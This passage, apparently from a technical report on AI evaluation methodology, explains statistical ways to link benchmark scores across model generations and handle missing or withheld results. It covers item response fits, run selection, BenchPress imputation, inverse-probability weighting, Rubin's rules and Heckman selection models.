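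Agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools such as a command line, are harder to link. Many older models accept only a few thousand tokens (word fragments) at a time and weren't trained to use tools. Such a model may score zero because it can't format a command, and the fit would count that zero as evidence about its coding or hacking ability. Agent tasks are also expensive to run. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a human expert an hour, and billions on one that takes a week.

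The best links are probably models from an intermediate generation that can handle both short questions and short agent tasks. Old benchmarks can also help. CAISI still includes two older benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench, when it fits its cyber scale, although its main cyber results now come from newer ones.

### Ranking the runs by their effect on the trend

The information formula covers one model and one benchmark, but a forecast depends on the distance between model generations. This table shows how different runs would improve the estimate of the distance from Old to New, assuming every benchmark has 100 questions and the analyst knows all the slopes.

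| Added evidence | New runs | Standard error of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.52 |
| Old on Hard | 1 | 0.45 |
| A second model of ability 2, on Easy and Hard | 2 | 0.42 |
| The same, if that model already has a score on Easy | 1 | 0.42 |
| Old and New on a third benchmark, of difficulty 2 | 2 | 0.33 |

A model that already has one of the two scores is often the cheapest good option. The third benchmark does best because it compares Old and New directly, with information of 0.105 per question in both runs. But this works only if the benchmark's slope is already known from other models' scores.

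Running Old on Hard helps more than its low information suggests, because it ties Old directly to the benchmark that New took. But the resulting estimate is sensitive to errors in the curve near the floor. If 1% of Hard's questions were so easy that every model got them right, Old's expected score would rise from 1.8% to 2.8%, and the fit would place Hard 0.45 units too close to Old. For a model of ability 2, the error would be only 0.08 units.

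In a larger table, the analyst can calculate the benefit of each candidate run from the current fit:

reduction in the trend's error variance = k² / (u + v)

In this formula, u is the current error variance of the distance between the model and the benchmark, and v is the noise variance of the new run, which is 1/(n·a²p(1 − p)) for n questions. The term k is the covariance between the error in that distance and the error in the trend. For Old on Hard, u is 0.23, v is 0.57 and the absolute value of k is 0.23, so the run reduces the trend's error variance of 0.27 by 0.067. A run with an expected score of 50% can still be unhelpful. For example, running New on a benchmark that no other model has taken doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the distance from Old to New.

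The formula treats the slopes as known. If they are uncertain, the analyst can simulate possible results for each candidate run, refit the scale each time and compare how much error each run would leave in the trend.

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, use a criterion of the same form to choose single questions, and divide the information gained by the expected cost. Dividing by cost also makes sense for whole benchmarks. The criterion should target the trend itself, because a set of runs that is good for one purpose can be poor for another. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), for example, benchmarks chosen by information criteria predicted the scores of held-out models less well than benchmarks chosen by other criteria.

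### One fixed setup

A new score can link two generations of models only if it is comparable with the scores it connects. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeating a run with identical prompts can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and that using a different harness (the software that presents the tasks and collects the answers) can change it by more than 5. If a new harness raised Middle's score on Hard from 11.9% to 16.9%, the estimated difficulty of Hard would fall by 0.41 units. This shift is almost as large as the link's standard error of 0.44, and adding questions would not reduce the shift.

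Ho and colleagues explain that, in the data behind the Epoch scale, Epoch AI's own runs use consistent setups and cover many of the same models, but external sources generally don't use the same scaffold (the code that lets a model act as an agent) for every model on a benchmark. When old scores come from a harness that no longer exists, the analyst can treat the old and new versions of the benchmark as separate benchmarks and link them by running the new version on several models that already have old scores.

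CAISI places 35 models on one scale using 15 benchmarks. It runs most agent tasks with the same simple agent and a fixed token budget for each benchmark. It also reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks to rule out configuration errors. Identical settings aren't always fair, because some models need a particular prompt to perform well. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, so CAISI used that prompt.

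An equal token budget can also put new models at a disadvantage. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that many earlier models soon stopped improving on cyber tasks when given more tokens, whereas models since November 2025 have benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger. A low limit would therefore understate progress in cyber ability. According to The Decoder, extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and it made little difference on a medical benchmark. Analysts can record scores at several budgets and fit the trend twice, once with a common budget and once with each model's best result.

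### Testing whether a skipped score was low

A run at the floor gives little information about difficulty, but it can test an assumption about a missing score. Suppose evaluators never ran Old on Hard because they expected it to score about 1.8%. If they were right, Old has about a 1% chance of answering six or more of 100 questions correctly. If its true rate is 10%, that chance is 94%. Six or more correct answers would therefore be strong evidence that the assumed score was too low.

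The test is much weaker at showing that the assumed score was too high. Old has a 16% chance of getting no questions right if its true rate is 1.8%, and a 61% chance if the rate is 0.5%, so a score of zero can't reliably distinguish between the two.

To extend this check to the whole table, the analyst might pick 30 empty cells at random from those that can still be run, run them all and compare the scores with the predictions. The average difference estimates how far unseen scores are from their predictions. The result doesn't cover withdrawn models, whose missing scores may differ from the rest.

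### Designs from educational testing

Examiners can compare two groups of students who take different tests by including some of the same questions in both. This is called the common-item non-equivalent groups design. If the first group averages 30% on the shared questions and the second averages 70%, the second group is about 1.7 units more able, treating each group as a single student and all slopes as 1. If each group then averages 50% on the rest of its own test, the remaining questions on the second test must be about 1.7 units harder than those on the first. Eggen and Verhelst's simulation used this design. For AI models, the groups are generations of models and the common items are benchmarks that evaluators keep running.

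*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes one way to choose common questions. It keeps a question if at least one model in a reference panel passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. This set may contain too few useful questions for a model far above or below the panel, so the method generates new questions near that model's level.

The number of linking models matters as much as the choice of questions. Costa examined two links between benchmark versions, one based on six shared models and the other on seven. Each link could reliably detect only changes in slope of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% change would take roughly 23 to 31 models with the same spread of scores. Fewer would be needed if the models' scores were more spread out, since doubling the spread helps about as much as quadrupling the number of models.

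For this reason, expected scores of 50% are ideal only when the slope is known. If the analyst must estimate both slope and difficulty, and the linking models' abilities are well established, the most efficient design has half of those models scoring about 18% and the other half about 82%.

Planned missingness saves runs by leaving some cells empty by design. For example, an evaluator can divide the benchmarks into four equal blocks, one common block and blocks A, B and C. Every model takes the common block and two of the others, assigned at random. With 30 models, ten take A and B, ten take A and C, and ten take B and C. This saves a quarter of the runs, and every pair of blocks still shares at least ten models. Because the empty cells are determined by random assignment, the missing scores are MCAR.

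Random assignment uses some runs on benchmarks that are far too hard or too easy for the model. The evaluator can instead assign blocks by release date or by earlier scores, which makes the gaps MAR as long as the analysis includes those dates or scores. The same applies to runs chosen with the ranking formula, since the choice depends on scores already in the table. The evaluator must also publish every result, however surprising, and record why any planned run failed, because dropping failures without comment could make the gaps MNAR again.

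The common block of benchmarks can be small. Zeng and Papailiopoulos selected five benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, whose scores predict the rest of a model's public results with a median error of 3.93 points. But a fixed block becomes less informative as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the five models in CAISI's main results all scored between 90% and 96%. Evaluators should introduce a replacement while some models still have informative scores on both the old and the new benchmark.

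### Choosing questions with the WILD dataset

An evaluator can also save money by running only part of a benchmark. Krumdick and colleagues tested this with the Wide-scale Item Level Dataset (WILD), for which they ran 65 models on all 109,564 questions from 163 tasks in 27 datasets. All the runs used the same evaluation framework.

The study fitted an item response model with several abilities to 55 of the models, then tried to predict the scores of the other ten on 112 tasks those ten had not taken. The method chose each question based on the model's earlier answers. After 16 questions, the average error was below 7 percentage points. This adaptive choice beat choosing all the questions in advance, except at the largest budgets. Taking each question's token use into account reduced the tokens needed to reach that accuracy from 141,000 to 22,000, but just picking the questions that used the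 fewest tokens worked poorly.

This could make old benchmarks useful again for linking old and new models. A new model may score 98% on a whole benchmark but about 50% on its hardest questions, and the method would choose those questions. Evaluators would have to check them for errors, because a wrong answer key also makes a question look hard.

The method is less useful for new benchmarks. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that adaptive selection usually requires questions whose difficulties are already known, and that a new benchmark may have none. Krumdick and colleagues divided the models at random, so their results don't show how well question difficulties estimated from old models work for much stronger new ones.

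WILD could help answer that question because it has no empty cells. An analyst can hide scores according to a mask copied from a real table, fit the scale, and compare the estimates with those from the full data. Revealing the hidden scores once in ranked order and once in random order would show whether the ranking finds good linking runs. WILD's answers also include the ways real models depart from the item response formula, which data simulated from that formula would lack. The complete table of answers behind *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* would allow the same test on safety questions.

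The main WILD data don't include reasoning models, and most of the tasks are short with clear right answers. In a small additional test on 16 tasks, Krumdick and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy when Claude Sonnet 4.6 used reasoning. Of the 65 models, 54 have open weights, and many of the recent ones are small, so ability doesn't rise steadily with release date as it does among frontier models. To imitate a table of leading models, an analyst would have to order the models by ability and invent release dates for them. Even then, the data couldn't show how well short questions link to long agent tasks.

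## Filling in missing scores by imputation

If nobody can run the missing evaluations, an analyst can fill the empty cells with predicted scores, which statisticians call imputation. An ability fit doesn't need this step because it uses only observed scores. If the gaps aren't ignorable, scores predicted from the same observed data usually have the same bias.

Some other calculations do need a full table. Plain averages are comparable only if every model was tested on the same benchmarks. Standard principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which models differ most, can't handle gaps, and neither can many machine-learning methods. *Coresets Before Score Sets* needed complete data to test small sets of questions against a full suite. It used a neural network trained on the observed answers to fill in the 4.3% that were missing. The network was not trained on the models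 held out for testing, so the paper filled each of those models' gaps with that model's own average.

A different calculation can sometimes make imputation unnecessary. Navasardyan and Davtyan ranked their 51 models on four benchmarks by recording which model in each pair scored higher on each benchmark both had taken. This gave 4,231 of a possible 5,100 comparisons. They left out the other 869, so they didn't have to impute the 19 missing scores, but the method ignores how far apart two scores are.

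Another option is to keep only the models with scores on every benchmark of interest. In the small example, that leaves only Middle. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix, the largest complete block with thirteen benchmarks has only six models. Two principal components explain 95.9% of the variance in that block, but this is weaker evidence that benchmark scores have a simple structure than it seems. Once the column averages are subtracted, six models can differ in at most five independent directions, so the top two components would explain at least 40% of the variance whatever the scores were. The models in such a block are also a selected group, since someone thought them worth testing on every benchmark.

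### Simple fills in the small example

Old has no score on Hard and New has none on Easy. The table shows the results of filling these two cells in different ways. The last column gives the distance in ability from Old to New, estimated from the completed set of scores by least squares on logits with all slopes set to 1.

| Rule for the two empty cells | Old on Hard | New on Easy | Gain in average score, Old to New | Ability gap |
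|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them empty | – | – | 0 points | 4 |
| The model's own average | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0 |
| Column mean | 31% | 69% | 19 points | 0.8 |
| Assumed 0% and 100% | 0% | 100% | 50 points | 6.9 |
| True scores | 1.8% | 98.2% | 48 points | 4 |

The column mean gives Old 31% on Hard, although its true score would be 1.8%. Only Middle and New have scores on Hard, and both are stronger than Old, so their average is a poor guide to Old's score. For the same reason, New receives 69% on Easy instead of 98.2%. Unlike the observed averages, the filled table shows some progress from Old to New, but less than half of the true gain.

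Imputation damages the ability gap more. Without it, the fit recovers the correct distance of four units, but filling in column means reduces the distance to 0.8. In a full table with equal slopes, the fitted distance between two models is the difference between their average logits. The distance from Old to New then depends on the two invented scores, while Middle's scores, the only real evidence about how much harder Hard is than Easy, have no effect on it.

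### Assumed zeros and METR's time horizons

Evaluators often skip a run because they expect a score of zero, so filling the cell with a zero seems natural. This does little harm to an average here, since the assumed score is off by less than two points. But the logit of zero is minus infinity, so before a logit fit the analyst has to replace the zero with a small positive number. The gap of 6.9 in the table comes from using limits of 0.1% and 99.9%, and with 1% and 99% it would be 4.6. A fit that measures errors in the scores themselves is less sensitive to this choice.

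METR assumed some scores were zero in its work on time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task the model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes skilled people. The study used 66 very short software tasks, 97 tasks from the HCAST suite that take people between a minute and 30 hours, and seven eight-hour research tasks from the RE-Bench suite. GPT-2, released in 2019, can read too little text at once to work with the software that ran the longer tasks, so METR gave it a score of zero on all of HCAST and RE-Bench.

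Their justification is that the far more capable davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, scored zero on the same tasks. That result comes from roughly 830 attempts, about eight per task. If the attempts were independent, an average success rate above 0.4% would be unlikely even for davinci-002. Kwa and colleagues also found that removing GPT-2's assumed zeros had a negligible effect on all their results.

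The design of the time-horizon method explains why the zeros are so harmless. It fits the curve

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the time people need for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is a slope for that model. The difficulty of a task is log t, which comes from timing people, and the method fits each model separately. An assumed zero for GPT-2 therefore can't make a task look harder or change another model's horizon. GPT-2's horizon is about two seconds, so the curve already predicts almost no success on tasks of a minute or more.

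An item response fit has no such protection, because it estimates difficulty from the scores. If the analyst assigns zeros to a whole generation of old models on a new benchmark, the benchmark's estimated difficulty rises, and so does the estimated ability of every new model that took it. An assumed zero is easiest to defend when a clearly stronger model has scored zero on the same tasks under the same conditions, when guessing earns nothing, and when the zero isn't used to estimate any difficulty. Even then, GPT-2's zeros describe its performance on long tasks rather than its programming skill.

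OpenAI no longer offers the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models that Kwa and colleagues at METR wanted to test. The team instead tested the closest available models, which OpenAI advertises as equivalent, and plotted the results at the originals' release dates. This imputes each missing score from a single similar model. If the substitutes are somewhat better than the originals, the early part of the trend will be too high and the estimated growth rate too low.

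### Regression on related benchmarks

Regression imputation predicts a model's missing score on one benchmark from its score on a related one. The analyst fits a line to the models that have scores on both benchmarks, then reads the prediction off the line. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested a version that fits a separate line for each of up to seven related benchmarks and averages the predictions, giving more weight to the lines that fit better. They avoided a single regression on all the related benchmarks because often only 5 to 12 models have scores on both benchmarks in a pair, too few to estimate many coefficients.

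Two benchmarks can also look more closely related than they are when few models have scores on both. For 127 of the 133 benchmarks in their matrix, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found another benchmark with an absolute correlation of at least 0.85. One of the highest correlations, 0.99, is between GDPval, which tests professional work, and WideSearch, which tests web search, but it is based on only five leading models. They warn that with so few models, all from the frontier, almost any two benchmarks will correlate, because the strongest model tends to come first on both.

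The method also leaves a cell empty if no related benchmark shares at least five models with the target, so regression tends to fail where the score matrix is emptiest. The cell for Old on Hard is an extreme case, because Middle is the only model with scores on both benchmarks, and one point does not determine a line.

### How BenchPress works

The main predictor in the work by Zeng and Papailiopoulos is called BenchPress. It uses low-rank completion, which assumes that a few numbers per model and a few per benchmark can reproduce the whole table. Item response theory makes a similar assumption. The logit of an expected score, a(θ − b), equals aθ − ab, which is one number per benchmark plus the product of one number for the model and one for the benchmark. BenchPress allows two such products. It works as follows:

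1. It converts percentage scores to logits, and leaves ratings such as those from Chatbot Arena as they are.
2. It standardises each column by subtracting the average of the observed values and dividing by their standard deviation. A value of 1 then means one standard deviation better than the average model tested on that benchmark.
3. It calculates an offset for each model, which is the model's average standardised value, and an offset for each benchmark.
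4. It fits the remainder with two numbers for each model (u₁ and u₂) and two for each benchmark (v₁ and v₂).
5. It adds the parts together, reverses the standardisation and converts the logits back to percentages.

In standardised units, the prediction is

predicted value = overall mean + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

BenchPress chooses the u and v values to minimise the sum of squared errors on the observed cells plus 0.1 times the sum of the squared u and v values. It solves for the models' values while holding the benchmarks' values fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats the two steps. This procedure, called alternating least squares, can reach different solutions from different starting points, so BenchPress averages ten runs from random starting points.

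The choice of two products came from testing. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid known scores and predicted them with a related method, the error was lowest with two products and rose with more. Two was also best in logits when they removed the 17 newest models together and predicted each one from the older models and two thirds of its own scores. In the completed table, the first dimension follows general capability, and the second separates benchmarks on coding and long texts from those on web search and competition mathematics.

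Imputation can itself produce patterns in the completed table, so the first dimension was checked against the original data. In the reported scores alone, 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with that dimension.

The small example shows a weakness in the standardisation. On Easy, Old is one standard deviation below the average of the two tested models, so its offset is −1. Old has no other score, which leaves nothing for the products to fit, and BenchPress predicts that Old would also be one standard deviation below average on Hard. But the average on Hard comes from stronger models, and the prediction is 11.9%, the same as Middle's score. Likewise, BenchPress predicts 88.1% for New on Easy. An ability fit to the filled-in table gives a distance of 2 instead of 4.

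Three models are far too few for a fair test of the method. In a larger table, the products can correct part of this error. But the offset always measures a model against the other models that took the same benchmarks, and in a table ordered by date, old and new models are compared with different sets of models. The penalty on the products pulls predictions towards these offsets.

### How accurate BenchPress is

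Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeatedly hid some of each model's known scores and compared 84 combinations of method and score transformation. The table gives some of the results.

| Method | Median error, in points | Hidden scores it could predict |
|---|---|---|
| Column mean (logits) | 10.0 | 100% |
| The model's average standing (raw scores) | 8.2 | 100% |
| Regression on related benchmarks (logits) | 4.7 | 79% |
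| Regression on similar models (logits) | 4.7 | 72% |
| Soft-Impute, another low-rank method (logits) | 5.1 | 100% |
| BenchPress | 4.6 | 100% |

BenchPress's median error is less than half that of the column mean. The two regressions have nearly as low a median error, but they skipped a fifth or more of the hidden scores, presumably the ones that were harder to predict. The median also doesn't show how bad the worst predictions are, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that a few errors are very large.

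The method works on other data too. On their August 2026 matrix, which has 129 models, 253 benchmarks and 15% of its cells filled, the median error was 4.43 points. On a matrix made from HELM, a public collection of evaluations, it was 2.87 points, compared with 4.12 for using each benchmark's median. The advantage was larger on a sparser collection called Every Eval Ever, where the method's median error was 2.89 points, compared with 7.00 for using the benchmark medians.

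They also asked GPT-5.5 to predict a model's hidden scores from its other results and those of the five models most similar to it. The median error was 3.50 points with the names of models and benchmarks visible and 4.70 with them removed. When it could see the names, GPT-5.5 may have recalled some scores from published leaderboards instead of predicting them, which it could not do for evaluations that nobody has run.

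The time-ordered test is more relevant to forecasting. It covers 27 models released after DeepSeek-R1 and up to GPT-5.1, each with more than 20 known scores. For each model, BenchPress learned only from models released earlier and a few revealed scores from the model itself. The median error was 9.20 points after one revealed score, 4.83 after five and 2.57 after ten.

These figures are lower than the typical error on hidden scores because each revealed score is counted as having zero error. For a model with 30 known scores, revealing ten makes ten of the 30 errors zero, so the overall median falls at the 25th percentile of the other 20. If the errors on hidden scores followed a bell curve, their medians would be about 9.6, 6.2 and 5.4 points. A few scores from the new model still help a great deal, but going from five to ten helps much less than it appears to in the published numbers. The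 3.93 points reported for the best five-benchmark set also counts revealed scores as having zero error.

### What makes a score hard to predict

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 factors that might affect the prediction error. Benchmarks were harder to predict when their scores varied more between models, when few models had taken them, and when no closely correlated benchmark was available. Models were harder to predict when they scored low, had few known scores, or had no close counterpart in the table. Models without reasoning were also harder to predict than those with it. Whether models came from the same company, or benchmarks from the same subject area, made no clear difference once the correlations were available. The error for the least predictable model was about 40 times that for the most predictable one.

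The recency test divided the models into three groups by release date. BenchPress learned from either the oldest or the middle group, then used three revealed scores from each of the newest models to predict their other scores. Its predictions were significantly better when it learned from the middle group (p = 0.002). Older models' scores are therefore less useful for predicting those of new models, even with the same method and number of revealed scores.

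Nearly all of these conditions are unfavorable for predicting old models' scores on new benchmarks. The models are weak and don't use reasoning, and the benchmarks have few scores, none of them from similar models. Predictions for new models on old benchmarks are likely to have smaller errors in percentage points, since strong models score near 100% on those benchmarks. But near 100%, an error of one point matters much more once the scores are converted to logits.

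BenchPress also estimates how reliable each prediction is, based on how much several prediction methods disagree and how well the surrounding scores support the prediction. Among the 20% of hidden scores whose predictions it rated most reliable, the median error was 1.83 points. An analyst could therefore fill only the cells with predictions rated reliable. That would be reasonable for a current leaderboard, but it would leave empty most of the cells that connect old and new models.

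Zeng and Papailiopoulos exclude predicting a much stronger model's scores from those of weaker models from the method's scope when the table contains no comparable model. They consider observational scaling laws better suited to that task. This alternative summarises each model by a few capability measures taken from a fixed set of standard benchmarks, then fits a curve from those measures to the score of interest.

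### Errors on cells that nobody chose to run

Every accuracy figure above comes from hiding known scores and predicting them. Those scores can be quite different from the ones that are actually missing.

In a hypothetical table of 1,000 cells, 500 pair a model with a benchmark of similar age. Evaluators ran 40% of these, and the average prediction error is 4 points. The other 500 pair a model with a much newer benchmark. Evaluators ran only 2% of these, and the average error is 15 points. Testing the method by hiding observed scores and predicting them covers 200 cells from the first group and 10 from the second, which gives an average error of 4.5 points. The average error on the 790 empty cells is 10.8 points, because 490 of them are in the second group.

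A better test hides scores in the same pattern as the real gaps. The analyst can remove every score that an older model has on a much newer benchmark, predict those scores together, and report the error separately for each age difference between model and benchmark. The test that hid scores from 17 new models at once came closer to this, although each model kept two thirds of its scores.

Hiding some published scores and testing how well a method predicts them cannot reveal the effect of withheld results, however the hidden scores are chosen. A method trained only on flattering scores can predict other flattering scores very well and still greatly overestimate the unpublished ones.

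### Weighting by the chance of observation

Statisticians can correct for uneven sampling by giving more weight to the kinds of cells that are rarely observed. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that popular models on popular benchmarks are over-represented in their table, which violates the even sampling that standard guarantees for matrix completion assume. If p is the probability that a cell has a score, weighting each observed cell by 1/p makes it represent itself and the similar cells that nobody ran. The average error over the whole table is then

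estimated error = (1/N) × Σ (error / p)

where N is the number of cells in the table and the sum runs over the cells with scores. Each cell enters the sum with probability p and counts 1/p times when it does, so on average it counts exactly once.

In the table of 1,000 cells, each observed common cell has a weight of 2.5 and each observed rare cell has a weight of 50. The estimate is (200 × 4 × 2.5 + 10 × 15 × 50)/1,000, or 9.5 points, which is the correct average for the whole table. To estimate the error on the empty cells alone, the analyst uses weights of (1 − p)/p and divides by the number of empty cells, which gives 10.8 points. The analyst can also use the same weights when fitting a low-rank model, so that errors on rarely tested combinations count more.

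The regression on the mask described earlier can supply the probabilities, but they must be accurate, and there must be enough rare cells. Here, ten scores determine most of the weighted average. If their errors have a standard deviation of 12 points, those errors alone give the average a standard error of about 2 points. Analysts often cap the largest weights to reduce this noise, but a cap gives rare cells too little weight and brings back part of the bias.

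Weighting fails for cells that had zero probability of being observed. If a provider withdrew a model before a benchmark came out, no evaluator could have run the model on that benchmark, and no observed cell can represent the missing one. The weighted average then covers only the cells that had some chance of being observed.

The problem is easy to miss because a logistic regression never returns a probability of exactly zero. By extending its curve, it may assign 0.1% to a combination that never occurs. The calculation then runs without a warning, even though the impossible cells are missing from the result.

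Withheld scores can cause the same breakdown. If a developer publishes only scores above 5%, a score of 1.8% can never appear in the table, and giving higher scores more weight can't replace it. Even if the developer sometimes publishes a poor result, the probability of publication depends on the score itself, which a regression on release dates, developers and costs does not include.

### Imputed scores in an ability fit

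Some analysts fill in the missing scores first, then fit abilities to the completed table as if every score were real. Poor predictions bias the result, as the column means did, and even perfect ones make it look more certain than it is without improving it.

Suppose the analyst uses the item response fit to predict that Old would score 1.8% on Hard and New 98.2% on Easy, then refits the scale to the full table. The distance from Old to New is still four units, but if every benchmark has 100 questions, the calculated standard error falls from 0.52 to 0.40. The smaller error overstates the precision, because the predicted scores add no new evaluation data.

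The effect is greater in a sparse table. In Ho and colleagues' matrix, the average model has scores on 7 of 38 benchmarks. Filling in the other 31 cells from those seven scores would make the fit count all 38 as real results, more than five times as many as the model has. If the benchmarks were equally informative, the model's error bar would shrink to about 43% of its proper width.

Heavy imputation can also harm accuracy, as one result from Zeng and Papailiopoulos shows. They applied observational scaling laws, which require a complete set of benchmarks, to their sparse table. When they used the eight benchmarks with the most scores and filled only the gaps in those, the median error was 5.94 points. When they filled the entire table, which was 77% empty, the error rose to 12.17 points, more than the column mean's error in their main comparison.

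Imputation can add information if it uses facts that the ability fit leaves out. For example, a model's size or training budget may help predict its missing scores. Including those facts directly in the population model for ability would add the same information without inventing data points.

### Multiple imputation and Rubin's rules

When an analysis does need a full table, multiple imputation keeps the uncertainty visible. The analyst fills the table several times, each time drawing the missing scores at random from the range of plausible values, and repeats the whole analysis on each version. Rubin's rules then combine the results. For K completed tables with estimates Q₁ to Q_K:

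combined estimate = average of the K estimates

total variance T = W + (1 + 1/K)B

W is the average of the variances that the K analyses report. It reflects the uncertainty that would remain if the table were full. B is the variance of the K estimates around their average, with K − 1 in the denominator, and reflects the uncertainty due to the missing scores. The factor 1 + 1/K accounts for using only K completed tables.

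Suppose five completed tables give rates of progress of 0.46, 0.50, 0.54, 0.58 and 0.62 units a year, each with a reported standard error of 0.04. The combined estimate is 0.54. W is 0.0016 and B is 0.004, so T is 0.0016 + 1.2 × 0.004, or 0.0064, and the standard error is 0.08. An analyst who had filled the table only once would have reported half of that. With so few tables, the 95% interval should come from a t distribution with

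(K − 1)(1 + W/((1 + 1/K)B))²

degrees of freedom, about 7 in this case. The interval runs from 0.35 to 0.73.

These rules work only if each random draw includes both the ordinary noise in a score and the uncertainty in the abilities, difficulties and slopes used to predict it. The ten random starts in BenchPress can't replace such draws, because they show how much the solution depends on the starting point, not the range of values that would fit the data equally well.

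The draws also have to be made jointly for all cells. If Middle is the only link and happened to score too high on Hard, every prediction for an old model on a new benchmark is too high as well. Drawing each cell independently would let these errors cancel out and make B far too small.

The imputation model should include everything the later analysis uses. For a trend over time, this includes release dates. Leaving them out flattens the trend in every completed table, much as assuming a single population does in a marginal fit. Every table then gives a rate that is too low, and because the rates differ little between tables, the estimate looks reliable.

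Multiple imputation takes more work than leaving the cells empty and gives nearly the same answer if the imputed scores are drawn from the same item response model that the analyst fits afterwards. The draws also usually assume that scores are missing at random (MAR). An analyst who suspects that developers withheld poor results can lower the imputed scores by an assumed amount δ, but cannot estimate δ from the observed scores.

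## Modelling the decision to run or report a score

A selection model deals with results that developers withheld because the scores were low, which weighting and imputation cannot correct for. It fits the score and the decision to run or report it together. The economist James Heckman developed the best-known version in the 1970s. A typical use is in bank lending, where the bank sees repayments only on the loans it granted, and its loan officers knew things about the applicants that are not in the data.

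### Two linked equations

For one model and one benchmark, let y be the logit of the score:

y = a(θ − b) + ε

the table contains y if c + u > 0

The error ε is normal with standard deviation σ. It covers luck and how much better or worse the model does on this benchmark than its general ability predicts. In the second equation, c is the part of the decision that known facts explain, such as the gap between release dates, and u is everything else, scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The chance that the score is visible is Φ(c), the share of a standard normal distribution below c.

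The two errors have a correlation ρ, which is positive if unexpectedly high scores are more likely than unexpectedly low ones to appear in the table. If ρ is zero, the model reduces to MAR, as *Quality control, data cleaning, imputation* (2021) points out, and the analyst can drop the second equation.

### The correction term

With jointly normal errors, ε equals ρσu plus a remainder unrelated to u. A visible score has u above −c, so its average error is ρσ times the average of u above that cutoff. For a standard normal variable, this average is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff, φ(c), divided by the share of the distribution above it:

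average error of visible scores = ρσλ, where λ = φ(c)/Φ(c)

Suppose a developer publishes only the results that come out above expectation. Publication then depends on ε alone, so ρ is 1. Half of the results are published, so c is 0 and λ is 0.399/0.5, or 0.80. Published scores are therefore too high by 0.80 standard deviations on average, which is 0.24 logits if σ is 0.3. With that excess, a model that should score 50% on a benchmark has a published score of 56%.

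| Share of scores visible | λ | Upward shift if ρ = 1 | Upward shift if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.06 logits | 0.03 logits |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

On a benchmark with a slope of 1, 0.24 logits is 0.24 units of ability, or about five months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. A constant shift mostly cancels out of a trend. But if developers published 90% of their results two years ago and publish only half today, the shift grows from 0.06 to 0.24, which overstates progress by 0.09 units a year.

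Selection also makes the published scores look too consistent. In the worked case, their standard deviation is 0.18 logits instead of 0.3, so error bars based on them are too short.

There are two usual ways to fit the model. In the two-step method, the analyst first regresses the mask on the known facts, calculates λ for every visible cell, and then adds λ to the score equation as an extra predictor, whose coefficient estimates ρσ. The other method maximises the likelihood of scores and mask together. An empty cell contributes Φ(−c), and a visible score contributes its ordinary normal density multiplied by

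Φ((c + ρe)/√(1 − ρ²)), where e = (y − a(θ − b))/σ

This factor is the chance that a score with that particular error would have become visible.

A developer that tests several variants and submits the best one is selecting scores without a fixed cutoff. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) models the submitted score as the highest of k private ones and shows that the correction depends on how strongly the variants' scores correlate. If equally good variants have errors with a correlation of 0.75, for example because they all answered the same questions, the upward bias is half what it would be with independent errors.

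### Why the model needs an excluded variable

To estimate ρ reliably, the analyst needs a variable that affects whether a score is visible but not the score itself. Economists call this an exclusion restriction, because the variable appears in the selection equation but is excluded from the score equation.

Suppose many equally able models take one benchmark, and their true average is −2 logits. A lottery obliges half of the developers to publish 90% of their results, while the others publish 20%. With σ at 0.3 and ρ at 0.5, the published averages are −1.97 and −1.79. Only the lottery can explain the gap of 0.18. The two groups' values of λ differ by 1.20, so ρσ is 0.18/1.20, or 0.15. The first group's λ is 0.20, and subtracting 0.15 × 0.20 from its published average gives the true average of −2.00. Without the lottery, an analyst who saw only the average of −1.79 couldn't tell whether the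 scores had been selected or the benchmark was slightly easier.

If both equations contain the same predictors, only the curvature of λ separates selection from ability. *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (2023) warns that identical predictors can make the terms nearly collinear. When the chance that a score is visible is between 16% and 84%, λ stays within 0.06 of a straight line. With σ at 0.3, estimating ρ would require detecting a bend of less than 0.02 logits.

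Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured the consequences by training neural networks on simulated data after a selection rule had hidden half of it. The correlation between the errors was 0.9. Without a correction, 90% intervals contained the true outcome only 64.4% of the time in the regions where data were scarcest. Weighting by the exact probability of selection lowered this to 43.1%, because it gave the most influence to the few visible points in those regions, which were also the most strongly selected. The two-step Heckman correction raised it to 88.9% and removed almost all the bias.

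All of these figures come from data with an excluded variable. When Howe removed that variable, the two-step intervals contained the truth only 40.3% of the time. The joint likelihood intervals still contained it 84.7% of the time, but only because they had become very wide. The joint method's predictions were off by 0.58 on average, more than the standard deviation of the noise, and it estimated the correlation at 0.14.

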